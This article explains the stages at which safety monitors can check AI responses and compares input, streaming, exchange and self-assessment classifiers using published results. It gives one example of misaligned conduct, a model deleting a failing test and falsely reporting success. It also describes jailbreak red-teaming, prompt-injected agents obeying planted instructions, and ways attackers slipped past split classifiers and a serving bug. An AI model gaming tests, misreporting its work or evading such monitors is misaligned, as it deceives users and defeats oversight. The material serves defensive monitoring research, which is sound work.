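# What a monitor can know at each stage of an AI response

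## How a response is produced and where it can be checked

A safety monitor is a system that reads an exchange with an AI model and judges whether it is harmful. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training fails often enough, particularly against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the refusals), that a separate check is worth having. Companies that offer the models therefore run monitors as a second line of defence. A monitor can check the exchange at several points, from the arrival of the request to well after the user has read the answer. An early check has less information to use, while a late one may keep the user waiting or come too late to keep harmful text off the screen.

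### From request to finished answer

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The model first processes the whole request, a stage that engineers call prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Legilimens*, put the loop into a line of notation. If p is the request and r_1 … r_i are the tokens written so far, then

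r_{i+1} ~ P(r | p, r_1 … r_i)

In words, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again, until it draws the special token that marks the end. (Some systems always take the likeliest token instead of drawing at random.)

The second half of an answer therefore does not exist while the first half is on the screen, so a monitor cannot read ahead. The request does not determine the answer either. In the Wi-Fi illustration, one model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. When Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven.

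Many services show the text while the model is still writing it (streaming). Users like to start reading at once, so services are reluctant to adopt a safeguard that prevents this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) lists a fast first token and support for streaming among the conditions a safeguard must meet to be practical.

### Four points at which a monitor can act

The earliest check happens before generation. A trained model called an input classifier scores the request together with any earlier conversation, and the service can refuse based on that score. This check can also run while the model is working, as in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), where the service sends the request to the model and the monitor at the same time. The monitor in *PGuard* (2026) reads the model's internal activations during prefill, so its verdict on the request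 is ready before the answer begins.

During generation, a monitor can repeatedly read the prefix, meaning the part of the response written so far. How often it does so is a design choice. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a range of schedules, from a check at every token to a single check at the last token. Their own system checks at the end of each sentence because, they argue, a single token carries too little meaning to judge. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, check tokens in batches. If a score gets too high, the service can cut the answer off. *PGuard* also allows for milder actions, such as reporting the problem or steering the rest of the answer.

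A check at token T can block the response only if the service has not yet released the text. At this third point, the model has finished, the monitor reads everything, and the user then sees either the whole answer or none of it.

What the model has written can differ from what the user has seen in other ways too. The AWS documentation page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's Bedrock service. In the synchronous mode, the default, the service holds each chunk of text until the monitor has scanned it. In the asynchronous mode, the user gets each chunk immediately while the scan runs in the background, and the service blocks only the text that comes after a detection. Yu and colleagues hold the text back by a sentence, so the user reads one sentence while the monitor checks the next and the model writes the one after that.

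Small faults in the software that serves responses can undo a correct detection. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their classifiers, an error in this software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged harmful content. One report looked like a complete jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

The last point at which a response can be checked is after delivery. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a page on its Azure OpenAI service, mentions monitoring for signs of abusive use in addition to filtering requests and responses. A check at this stage is too late to keep the user from reading the response, but it can draw on many exchanges at once, and the operator can still close an account or improve the filters.

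### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier outputs a number, and the service acts when that number is above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless users. Researchers count both the harmful exchanges a classifier misses and the harmless ones it flags. Mishra and colleagues, for example, further trained Meta's Llama Guard classifier on their own data and tested it on 6,998 complete exchanges, of which about 249 (3.56%) were harmful.

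The monitor's recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it flagged, was 0.876, so it caught about 218 and missed 31. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.749, which implies about 291 flags, 73 of them wrong. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.807. It wrongly flagged about 73 of 6,749 harmless exchanges, a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

One flag in four was wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, because harmless exchanges outnumbered harmful ones by 27 to 1. F1 also depends on this ratio. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless exchanges, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.93. An F1 score from a benchmark with many harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to how many users a monitor will wrongly flag.

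The imbalance is almost certainly even greater in ordinary traffic, so developers often set a threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of one system so that it would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a dataset of user conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of the real traffic they ran it on.

### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

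"Harmful" covers two problems. In misuse, a user gets harmful help from the model. In misaligned behaviour, the model does something harmful or deceptive that the user did not ask for. For example, it might delete a failing software test and report that all tests pass.

A monitor can often detect a user's intended misuse before the model responds, because the user has to ask for something and the request often shows the purpose unless the user disguises it. But the request that comes before the deleted test is innocent, so even from a perfect reading of it, a monitor could learn only how often this model does such things.

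Much of the evidence on when to check comes from work on misuse. Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers to stop users getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mention misalignment only as a threat the method could be extended to cover. Mishra and colleagues label an exchange harmful if the response complies with a malicious intent, a definition that excludes cases where a model deceives a well-meaning user.

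### Why more text should help

Intuitively, a monitor should do better when it sees more of the response. Probability theory makes this claim precise and shows its limits. Let F_t be the request plus the first t tokens of the response, so F_0 is the request alone and F_T is the whole exchange. An ideal judge would use all of F_t to compute exactly P(harm | F_t), the probability that the finished exchange will be harmful.

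Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, interpret this quantity as the average harm over the model's plausible continuations of the prefix. In their example, the words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain nothing dangerous yet, but the score should already be high if the likely continuations are harmful.

The ideal judge's expected error cannot rise as t grows, because a judge at token 200 has everything that was available at token 100 and could ignore the extra hundred tokens and decide the same way. Extra text can still mislead the judge in a single case. For example, a harmless essay on the history of poisons may look worse in the middle than it did at the start.

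The argument holds only if the later judge keeps all the information the earlier judge had, and some real designs don't meet this condition. An output-only classifier reads the response without the request, so it lacks F_0 and is not guaranteed to outperform an input classifier, even though it sees the full response. Exchange classifiers meet the condition because they read both the request and the response.

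The ideal judge's probability also has an expected later value equal to its present one:

E[ P(harm | F_{t+1}) | F_t ] = P(harm | F_t)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If a judge who now gives a probability of 10% expected to give 20% a sentence later, the judge would already have reason to say 20%. The probability will move, sometimes sharply, but nobody with the same evidence can predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

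Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the property to put a price on deciding early. They study whether an answer is unreliable, not whether it is harmful, but the algebra is the same. Write M_t for the judge's estimate after t tokens, and let the judge stop reading at token τ. The penalty is the average squared gap between M_T, the estimate with everything read, and M_τ. That gap is the sum of all the updates the judge never made. Squaring the sum produces cross terms between pairs of updates, and these average to zero, because no update is predictable from what came before it. What remains is

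E[(M_T − M_τ)²] = E[ Σ_{t>τ} (M_t − M_{t−1})² ]

How much accuracy a judge loses by stopping early depends on how far the unread tokens would have moved its estimate, not on how many there are. A judge can skip a thousand tokens of predictable elaboration and lose almost nothing, but missing a single closing sentence that reveals the purpose of the rest may make its estimate much less accurate.

The martingale property also limits false alarms from repeated checks. Suppose the ideal judge starts with a 10% probability that a response will be harmful, and stops the response if that probability reaches 60%. However often the judge checks, at most one response in six (10 divided by 60) can reach 60%, and at least 60% of those that do would have ended up harmful.

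### Where real classifiers fall short of the ideal

Many real classifiers are trained only on complete texts but then have to score fragments. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) attributes their weaker performance on unfinished answers to this mismatch. Similarly, *Run One, Get Two* (2026) argues that a classifier trained only on a label at the last token may judge finished responses well but still miss harm as it emerges.

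At the threshold suited to complete responses, the retrained Llama Guard flagged almost every exchange in the test set when it had no response to read, but about 4% when the response was complete. A drop that was predictable before the first token is hard to reconcile with the martingale property. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on the response because its developers built it to read one.

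WildGuard, another classifier for complete responses, does worse on partial ones. Yu and colleagues tested it on StreamSafe, their collection of conversations with labels for each sentence. It reached an F1 of 95.4% on full responses. When they ran it on growing prefixes, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at least once. Some increase in false flags is expected, since every extra check is another chance to be wrong. But a streaming service cannot retract a decision to stop, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so each of those flags would have cut off a harmless answer.

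Larger models can also drift predictably. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) asked language models to reason about forecasts, contested moral and political questions, and reviews of scientific papers. They measured whether a model's starting belief predicted how that belief would change, which it should not do for a rational reasoner. Across models and subjects, the starting belief commonly did predict the change, with models growing surer of whatever they had initially leaned towards. The study did not test safety judgements, but a monitor made by prompting a language model might well have the same bias, and a developer could run the same test on its harm scores.

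### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and assumes an ideal judge. A request has a 10% chance of leading to a harmful answer. Letting a harmful answer through (a miss) counts as a loss of 5 units, and blocking a harmless one counts as a loss of 1.

If the judge has to decide from the request alone, the expected loss is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 for allowing it and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for blocking it, so the judge allows it. Blocking is better when the probability of harm is above one in six.

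Suppose the judge now reads half the answer before deciding, and at that point 15% of responses look 60% likely to be harmful and the rest look about 1.2% likely. (The average is still 10%, as the martingale property requires.) The judge blocks the first group and allows the second. Wrong blocks add 0.15 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.06 to the expected loss and misses add 0.85 × 0.012 × 5, or about 0.05, for a total of about 0.11. The loss is lower than the earlier 0.5 only because the judge's decisions changed. If the first half had instead split the responses into groups at 15% and 5%, the judge would have known more but still allowed everything, and the expected loss would have stayed at 0.5.

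But if the service was streaming, half of each blocked answer is already on the user's screen. If half an answer does half the harm, the 9% of responses that were harmful and that the judge stopped have each done 2.5 units of harm, which adds 0.225 and brings the total to 0.335. This assumption is crude, since a recipe whose crucial step comes last does little harm by the midpoint, while a leaked password does all of its harm in one line.

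If the judge is certain once the answer is complete, waiting until then removes the errors. This only helps if the service withholds the text in the meantime, since otherwise the user has already read every harmful answer in full and the loss is back at 0.5. The service must therefore withhold every answer, including the nine in ten that are harmless. Let d be the loss from withholding a whole answer, and suppose that the loss from withholding half an answer is d/2.

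| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Decide at the request | 0.5 |
| Stream, and check halfway | 0.335 |
| Hold the first half, check it, then stream the rest | 0.11 + d/2 |
| Hold the whole answer and check at the end | d |

A monitor that waits for more tokens gets more evidence but acts later, and the user has either already read those tokens or is still waiting to read them. If delay does little harm (d below 0.22), the service should wait for the whole answer. Between 0.22 and 0.45 it should hold the first half, and above 0.45 it should stream the answer and accept some exposure. The table also makes the generous assumption that the monitor is certain once it has read the whole answer. Two people who labelled 1,050 complete exchanges for Mishra and colleagues agreed on 92.6% of them, with one marking 161 as harmful and the other 103. Any errors that remain after a full reading make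 waiting less useful than the table suggests.

The best choice can depend as much on the penalty for a miss as on the delay. If that penalty rises from 5 to 100, even a 1.2% chance of harm is too high to let through. The halfway check then can't clear anyone, so the service must either refuse at the request, with a penalty of 0.9, or hold back the whole answer, with a penalty of d.

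## What the request alone reveals

An input classifier has access only to the request and any earlier messages. These usually make the topic clear, but the topic reveals little about the user's purpose. A question about chlorine gas may come from a would-be poisoner, a swimming-pool attendant or a student of the First World War. The classifier therefore also has to infer the purpose from what the user says about it and the kind of detail they want.

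*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open input classifier from the company Astroware AI, describes one way to teach this. For every category of harmful request, the developers generated harmless counterparts that kept the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but changed the purpose to one of nine legitimate ones, such as legal, historical, clinical or journalistic. The pool of training data held about 156,000 of these counterparts, so a classifier that relied on keywords would have done badly in training.

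Some users disguise their requests, for instance with role-play or an encoding. The HaloGuard developers put the same disguises on harmless and harmful examples, so that a disguise alone would not count against the user. Sharma and colleagues, however, trained their input classifier to block requests that set up a private code with the model, because their output-only classifier could not have decoded an answer written in that code.

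Earlier messages matter because a purpose may emerge over several turns, but a conversation can be too long for a classifier to read at once. HaloGuard splits the text into overlapping windows and flags the whole conversation if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes. This method would still miss a harmful purpose spread so thinly that every window looks innocent.

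### One request, several possible answers

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A parent and a poisoner could both send this message, which makes it a "dual-use" request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of how models handle such requests, sorts the answers into four modes. The model can refuse. It can discuss the topic in general terms, explaining that some cleaners react dangerously and should never be combined. It can turn the question into a safer one, such as how to store the products, and answer that in detail. Or it can answer directly, and may go on to give the quantities and conditions that make the gas most dangerous.

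An input classifier gives the request the same score in all four cases, because the request alone doesn't show whether the model will refuse or how much detail it will give. Blocking the request deprives the parent of a useful warning, but allowing it relies on the model responding in a safe mode. In the *OpenSafeIntent* tests, direct answers to dual-use requests were often unsafe. High-level answers were sometimes unsafe too, since leaving out the procedure did not always remove the risk.

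Newer training methods make it even harder to predict the answer from the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training its models to judge the intent behind a request and began to reward them for safe and helpful output. In the paper's comparisons, GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer on dual-use requests and more helpful than the older o3. Such a model is supposed to give a partial answer to a doubtful request, so a monitor that knows the request is doubtful can infer less about what the user will read.

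A harmless request can also get a harmful reply. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the example of an ordinary question about how toxic a pesticide is, where the answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. (Misconduct by the model, like the deleted software test in the previous section, can follow a harmless request too.)

### Prompt risk and response risk in pairs

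*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a 2026 paper by Hu, Wei and Atluri of Microsoft, measured how often request and answer differ in this way by labelling both in 1,250 exchanges. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at every level of severity. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 the other 961, with no system prompt and content filters switched off.

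Annotators then rated the severity of each prompt and each response separately in each category, as 0 (Safe), 1 (Low), 2 (Medium) or 3 (High). The scale condenses the eight levels of Microsoft's Azure moderation service. Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the exchanges and settled their disagreements with two other reviewers. One of the original annotators then labelled the rest. In the study, a text counts as harmful if it is rated Low or above in any category.

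Most responses were milder than their prompts. Severity fell in 763 exchanges (61%), stayed the same in 447 (36%) and rose in 40 (3%). The researchers then asked what would happen if an operator used a harmful prompt as the trigger for reviewing the response. They report a precision of 0.128 and a recall of 0.773, which correspond to these counts:

| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
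| Harmful prompt (reviewed) | 109 | 745 | 854 |
| Harmless prompt (not reviewed) | 32 | 364 | 396 |
| Total | 141 | 1,109 | 1,250 |

With an input classifier that judged the harmfulness of prompts as well as the human annotators did, the operator would review 854 responses to find 109 harmful ones, and would miss 32. A random sample of 854 exchanges would include about 96 harmful responses, so the prompt labels did only slightly better than chance. A better classifier would not help, because the labels came from human annotators.

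The 32 misses follow from the definition of the trigger, since each began with a prompt that the annotators had marked Safe. In one case the prompt was a single sentence stating that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The model described how the device crushes fingers and breaks bones. The annotators rated this reply Medium for violence, though a history teacher might not consider it harmful.

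The request is a weak guide to whether a response contains anything objectionable, but a better one to whether it contains something serious. Of the 32 missed responses, 29 were of Low severity and three were Medium. The other 36 Medium responses and all seven High ones followed prompts labelled harmful. Even among harmful prompts, only 5.0% led to a response of Medium severity or worse, compared with 0.8% of harmless prompts.

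The scale also measures explicitness more than danger. One of the seven High responses consisted largely of advice on using bondage equipment without injury.

The topic of a harmful prompt helped predict the model's response. The model gave a sexually harmful response to 25% of harmful prompts about sex (47 of 189), while the equivalent rate for hate, violence and self-harm was between 7% and 11%. An operator who knows which topics a model handles poorly can therefore predict more from a request than a general harm label would allow.

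Hu, Wei and Atluri repeated the analysis on 600 public prompts, using GPT-5 to grade six models' responses to each. The share of harmful prompts that drew harmful responses ranged from 7.4% for gpt-oss-120b to 27.0% for Grok 4. For gpt-oss-120b, harmless prompts drew harmful responses slightly more often (8.6%) than harmful prompts did. A request's label can therefore help predict harmful responses from one model but not from another.

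The public results depend on an automatic grader, and the researchers' own tests show that such graders are fallible. On the original exchanges, GPT-5 caught 92% of the prompts that people had labeled harmful, but only 48% of the responses. Its false alarm rate was about 4% on prompts and 5% on responses. Nearly half of its mistakes on responses involved educational or explanatory text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) gives a reason to expect harm to be easier to detect in responses, since a response usually states its harm openly while a prompt may leave the intent to be inferred. In its experiments, explicit reasoning about subtle intent mattered for prompts but not for responses. Both findings can be true, because the harmful responses in the Microsoft data were mostly mild, and the harm appeared within long, otherwise acceptable texts.

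The annotators wrote the prompts to cover the levels of a severity scale, so the 1,250 exchanges are no guide to how common harm is in real traffic. All of them are in English and one turn long. Few of the prompts look like serious attempts to get around the model's refusals, which are where a separate monitor matters most.

### Blocking requests in practice

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,250 exchanges to test an actual filter, the Azure moderation service. It set the threshold for harm at Medium, which leaves 46 harmful answers. It also counted how many users got a useful answer, meaning one that was shown, safe and relevant to the request.

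| What the filter checks | Exchanges blocked | Harmful answers shown | Useful answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 46 | 1,175 |
| The request | 622 | 16 | 598 |
| The answer | 120 | 30 | 1,071 |
| Both | 651 | 12 | 573 |

Checking the request stopped more harmful answers (30) than checking the answer did (16). But it blocked half of all exchanges, about 21 for each harmful answer it stopped, compared with 7.5 when the filter read the answer. The answer check may have stopped fewer harmful answers partly because the filter is designed more for short, prompt-like text.

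Many of the useful answers lost in the drop from 1,175 to 598 were probably refusals, because the study counts a refusal as useful if it addresses the request and offers a safe alternative. Getting a stock notice instead of a considered refusal matters little to a user who asked for something vile, but a user who wrote about self-harm may have lost the number of a crisis line. The clearest loss is the harmless requests that the filter blocked, and there the gap is much smaller. The filter blocked 41 when it checked requests and 26 when it checked answers.

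Checking requests has a smaller benefit and a smaller drawback on ordinary traffic. Hu, Park and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs through two set-ups, one that checked only the answer and one that also checked the request. Based on the published rates, the first blocked 172 exchanges and let through about 120 harmful answers, while the second blocked 224 and let through about 118. Checking the request therefore blocked 52 more exchanges and prevented about two harmful answers. Privacy rules kept people from reading the text, so automatic graders supplied the harm labels, and a difference of two is well within the error of such labels. Blocking 52 more exchanges to prevent two harmful answers doesn't seem worthwhile if the harm is crude language, but it might be very worthwhile if the harm involves weapons.

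### An early test against determined attackers

Sharma and colleagues studied the weapons case in January 2025, using a prototype that is now mainly of historical interest. They had paid outsiders to attack a version of Claude guarded by an input classifier and an output-only classifier. To find out what each part contributed, they ran a random 10% of the attackers' prompts against four set-ups. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half as much of the forbidden detail as a model with no safety training would give when asked the question directly.

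| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training alone | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Out of 1,000 such attacks, about 140 would succeed against safety training alone. The input classifier would cut that to 20, and the output classifier would stop 15 of those.

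Safety training did very little here, whereas it handled most of the harmful prompts in the Microsoft study. The attackers had designed their prompts to get past refusals, so the classifiers had to do the filtering. Even the model without safety training gave the information in only 16% of cases. Sharma and colleagues suspect that attackers changed the meaning of their questions so much to evade the safeguards that the answers no longer contained the information they wanted.

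The input classifier stopped 120 of those attacks and the output classifier stopped 15. But the researchers added the input classifier first, so its count includes every attack that either one could have stopped. These results therefore do not show that the input classifier is eight times as effective as the output classifier. The researchers report no result for the output classifier alone.

The prototype achieved these low attack success rates while also refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept in a product. The classifiers were still clearly picking out attacks, since refusing 44% of attacks at random would have reduced the 140 successes only to about 78. An improved version wrongly refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and did even better on the same attack prompts, though nobody had written those prompts to defeat this version. Anthropic's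 2026 successor to these classifiers judges the answer together with the request.

### The case for checking the request

Checking the request can stop an exchange before the model writes anything harmful and before the operator pays for an answer. This matters more when the model can also take actions. Hu, Park and colleagues point out that a filter on the response may run after the model has used a tool, and blocking the text does not undo the action.

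The classifier also has a finished text to judge. It does not face the problem from the previous section of a classifier trained on whole texts and then asked to score fragments. In ordinary chat the text is short, too. The median prompt in the Microsoft study was 21 tokens long and the median response 221. (The advantage disappears for AI agents that read long documents and tool results. Hu, Wei and Atluri cite one company, Manus, whose agents take in about 100 tokens for each one they write.)

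Recent input classifiers do well on the standard tests. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model (0.8 billion parameters) averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 across seven benchmarks of labelled prompts, and a 4-billion-parameter version averaged 92.1. The best other open classifier in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, reached 87.0. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of the harmful ones.

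The developers reviewed 1,420 of the apparent errors on English prompts and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. For example, the benchmarks had labeled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting such labels lowers the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, the reviewers applied the same written policy that had shaped the training data, so the corrected figure shows that the classifier follows its developers' policy, not that other people would agree with it. The reviewers attributed only 3% of the false alarms to wrong labels.

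Performance was also much worse in some languages. The smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in the group of mostly European languages. A service that blocked prompts based on these scores would be nearly unusable for many people in South Asia. The developers call input scoring "necessary but not sufficient".

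### What a benchmark score for requests measures

An F1 of 90 on harmful prompts means that the classifier's decisions largely match the labels people gave the prompts. An operator who wants to prevent harmful answers also needs to know how well those decisions predict harmful answers. The Azure filter's results can be used to compute both scores for the same decisions.

The annotators rated 618 of the 1,250 prompts Medium or High. The filter blocked 622 prompts, including 581 of those 618, for a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.94. These would be impressive benchmark results. Measured against the model's answers, the same 622 blocks prevented 30 of 46 harmful ones, for a precision of 0.05, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.09. Much of the drop is because harmful answers were rare. A filter that blocks 622 exchanges to stop at most 46 harmful answers cannot have a precision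 above 0.07, and a benchmark of prompts does not measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

Classifiers' scores on prompts do not reliably show how they will rank on responses. In figures that Lenin and colleagues collected, the classifier PolyGuard-Qwen scored slightly higher than WildGuard on prompts (87.0 to 85.8) but much lower on responses (72.9 to 81.4).

The same gap appears across seven models in data from Mishra and colleagues. The prompt's label and the response's label agreed on 50.46% of 41,944 exchanges, barely more than chance, and at least 93% of the responses to "malicious" prompts were safe. The labels exaggerate the gap somewhat, because two of the four sources use "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not ask for anything dangerous.

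The request contains some information about the answer. Mishra and colleagues also retrained several classifiers to judge whether the models' responses were harmful, then tested them without the response. Retraining raised the F1 of one of these, a small prompt-injection detector from ProtectAI, from 0.15 to 0.53 on prompts alone. On their test set, the retrained detector would have caught about 152 of the 249 harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 175. When it could also read the response, it caught about 188 and wrongly flagged 104.

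Request checks are weak in good part because developers train them to predict whether a request is harmful, which is a poor substitute for predicting whether a particular model will answer it harmfully. A classifier can learn something about the model's likely answer from the request alone. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, and the classifier would need retraining when the operator changes the model. But the tested classifiers learned from exchanges that included the response, and one trained only on requests might do better.

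Another approach is to ask the model itself which way it is leaning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, take the request and measure how probable the model finds various stock openings, some that agree to help and some that refuse. The score is

s(x) = (average log-probability of the refusing openings) − (average log-probability of the agreeing openings)

where x is the request. If the score is above a threshold, the method flags the request as harmful. The computation takes about as long as producing the first token of an answer, because the model has already processed the request. Average F1 over five benchmarks ranged from 78.6 to 86.1, depending on the model.

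Yang and colleagues scored the method against labels on requests. It flags requests that the model is inclined to refuse, which is a problem for predicting harmful answers because those requests are the least likely to produce them. A successful jailbreak makes the model more willing to agree, and so lowers the score in the cases where a monitor is needed. The measurement might be more useful combined with a separate classifier. A request that the classifier flags as dangerous and that the model seems ready to answer deserves more attention than one the model is about to refuse.

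## What the completed response reveals

Once the model has finished, a monitor can assess the full response instead of predicting it. The text shows whether the model complied, how specific its help was, and how the parts of the answer fit together.

### Compliance, detail and structure

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), testers at the company Scale AI, recommend scoring the user's request and the model's answer separately, then using both scores to decide how serious a case is. On their 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks, models again differed widely. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

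*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) shows how much depends on whether the model complied. It reports an experiment on prompt injection, where a stranger plants an instruction in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may follow it as if the user had written it. In 1,881 of the 2,828 transcripts built for the experiment, the agent carried out the stranger's instruction, and in the other 947 it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task.

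They then compared monitors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, while monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. The likely reason is that the malicious instruction appears in every transcript, including the ones where the agent ignored it, so its presence says nothing about the outcome. (One open model, Gemma 4, wrote both the agent's messages and the replies from its tools, and real agents may be harder to judge.)

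A model can also comply without helping much. To measure how much an answer helps, Cunningham and colleagues have a language model write a rubric, or checklist, for each test question. Other calls to a language model then count how many points the answer meets. A rubric for baking sourdough bread might include the ratio of flour to water, the length of the rise and the oven temperature. An answer that only recommends good flour and patience would meet none of these points, while a full recipe would meet them all.

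A detailed answer may still be wrong. Some attackers make the model disguise what it writes, which makes it worse at its task. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A monitor therefore can't infer from an answer's length and detail that it would work, unless the monitor has enough expertise in the subject to check.

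The finished text also lets the monitor read each part in light of the rest. An answer might quote a racist pamphlet for three paragraphs and then rebut it. A list of materials, a table of temperatures and a note on storage might each look ordinary but together form a dangerous procedure. To test whether monitors notice how a conversation turns out, Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 "refusal twins". Each copies a harmful conversation up to a chosen point, where the agent refuses instead of continuing. A monitor that stopped reading just before the refusal would have to give both versions the same score.

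### Reading the response with and without the request

Suppose a model's whole response is "Use about twice that much and stir it into the sauce. She won't taste it." This is harmless if the user asked how to get a toddler to eat more spinach, but dangerous if the user asked about giving someone a sedative. An output-only classifier might well flag the spinach advice as a poisoning, and more training on responses would not help, because the response is identical in both cases. An exchange classifier can tell the two cases apart because its input includes the user's question.

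In Anthropic's earlier system, one classifier read the input and another read only the output. Cunningham and colleagues describe how attackers exploited this split by getting the model to write answers that looked harmless without the request. The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which first judges the request alone and then reads the response alongside it.

To compare the two designs, the researchers asked people to attack each one. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

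| | Separate input and output-only classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query. It also refused less ordinary traffic, roughly 380 exchanges per million instead of 730, so extra refusals do not explain its better result.

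But the counts of vulnerabilities are small. If the two systems were equally weak, and each of the 15 vulnerabilities was equally likely to turn up in any query, we would expect the exchange classifier to have three or four of them, because it received about a quarter of the queries. It would have two or fewer by luck about one time in four. A later cascade built from exchange classifiers had nearly the same rate as the exchange classifier (five in 569,000 queries), which makes luck a less likely explanation.

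The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is a more serious problem. The input and exchange classifiers were both versions of Claude Haiku 3.5, but the output-only classifier was a smaller model. The new system therefore used a larger model to read responses, which is why it cost 50% more, and that model might have caught more attacks even without seeing the request. Testing an output-only classifier of the same size as the exchange classifier would have shown whether seeing the request helped.

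The exchange classifier's results are more impressive because it had no special training for the job. The researchers had trained it to judge requests, and they simply had it read the responses too.

Both systems checked the response while the model was writing it, so the comparison supports reading the request along with the response but doesn't show how much a monitor gains by waiting until the end. More context can also make a monitor less accurate. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Arike and others that monitors of AI agents often do better when they see less, and one of the monitors in their benchmark first picks out the relevant quotations and then judges only those. A long conversation may distract a classifier from the one passage that matters. For that reason, an operator might keep an output-only classifier as well as an exchange classifier, a combination that Cunningham and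 colleagues mention but did not test.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

A monitor that runs after the model has answered can run more slowly, so the operator can use a much more capable judge. But having a large model reread every conversation is expensive. In October 2026, Anthropic described a method called self-assessment, which avoids most of this expense by using the model that has just read the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*).

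After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact assessment, which records:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence reason for the assessment

The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment, and neither is included in the rest of the conversation. 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), an account of the method on a Chinese news site, includes two of Anthropic's examples. In one, Claude helped a user build ransomware step by step, then gave the conversation the highest priority score, 10, and recorded that it had not refused. In the other, Claude refused the user's request and gave the conversation a 5. The scores reflect both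 the request and the answer, much as Oathout and colleagues recommend.

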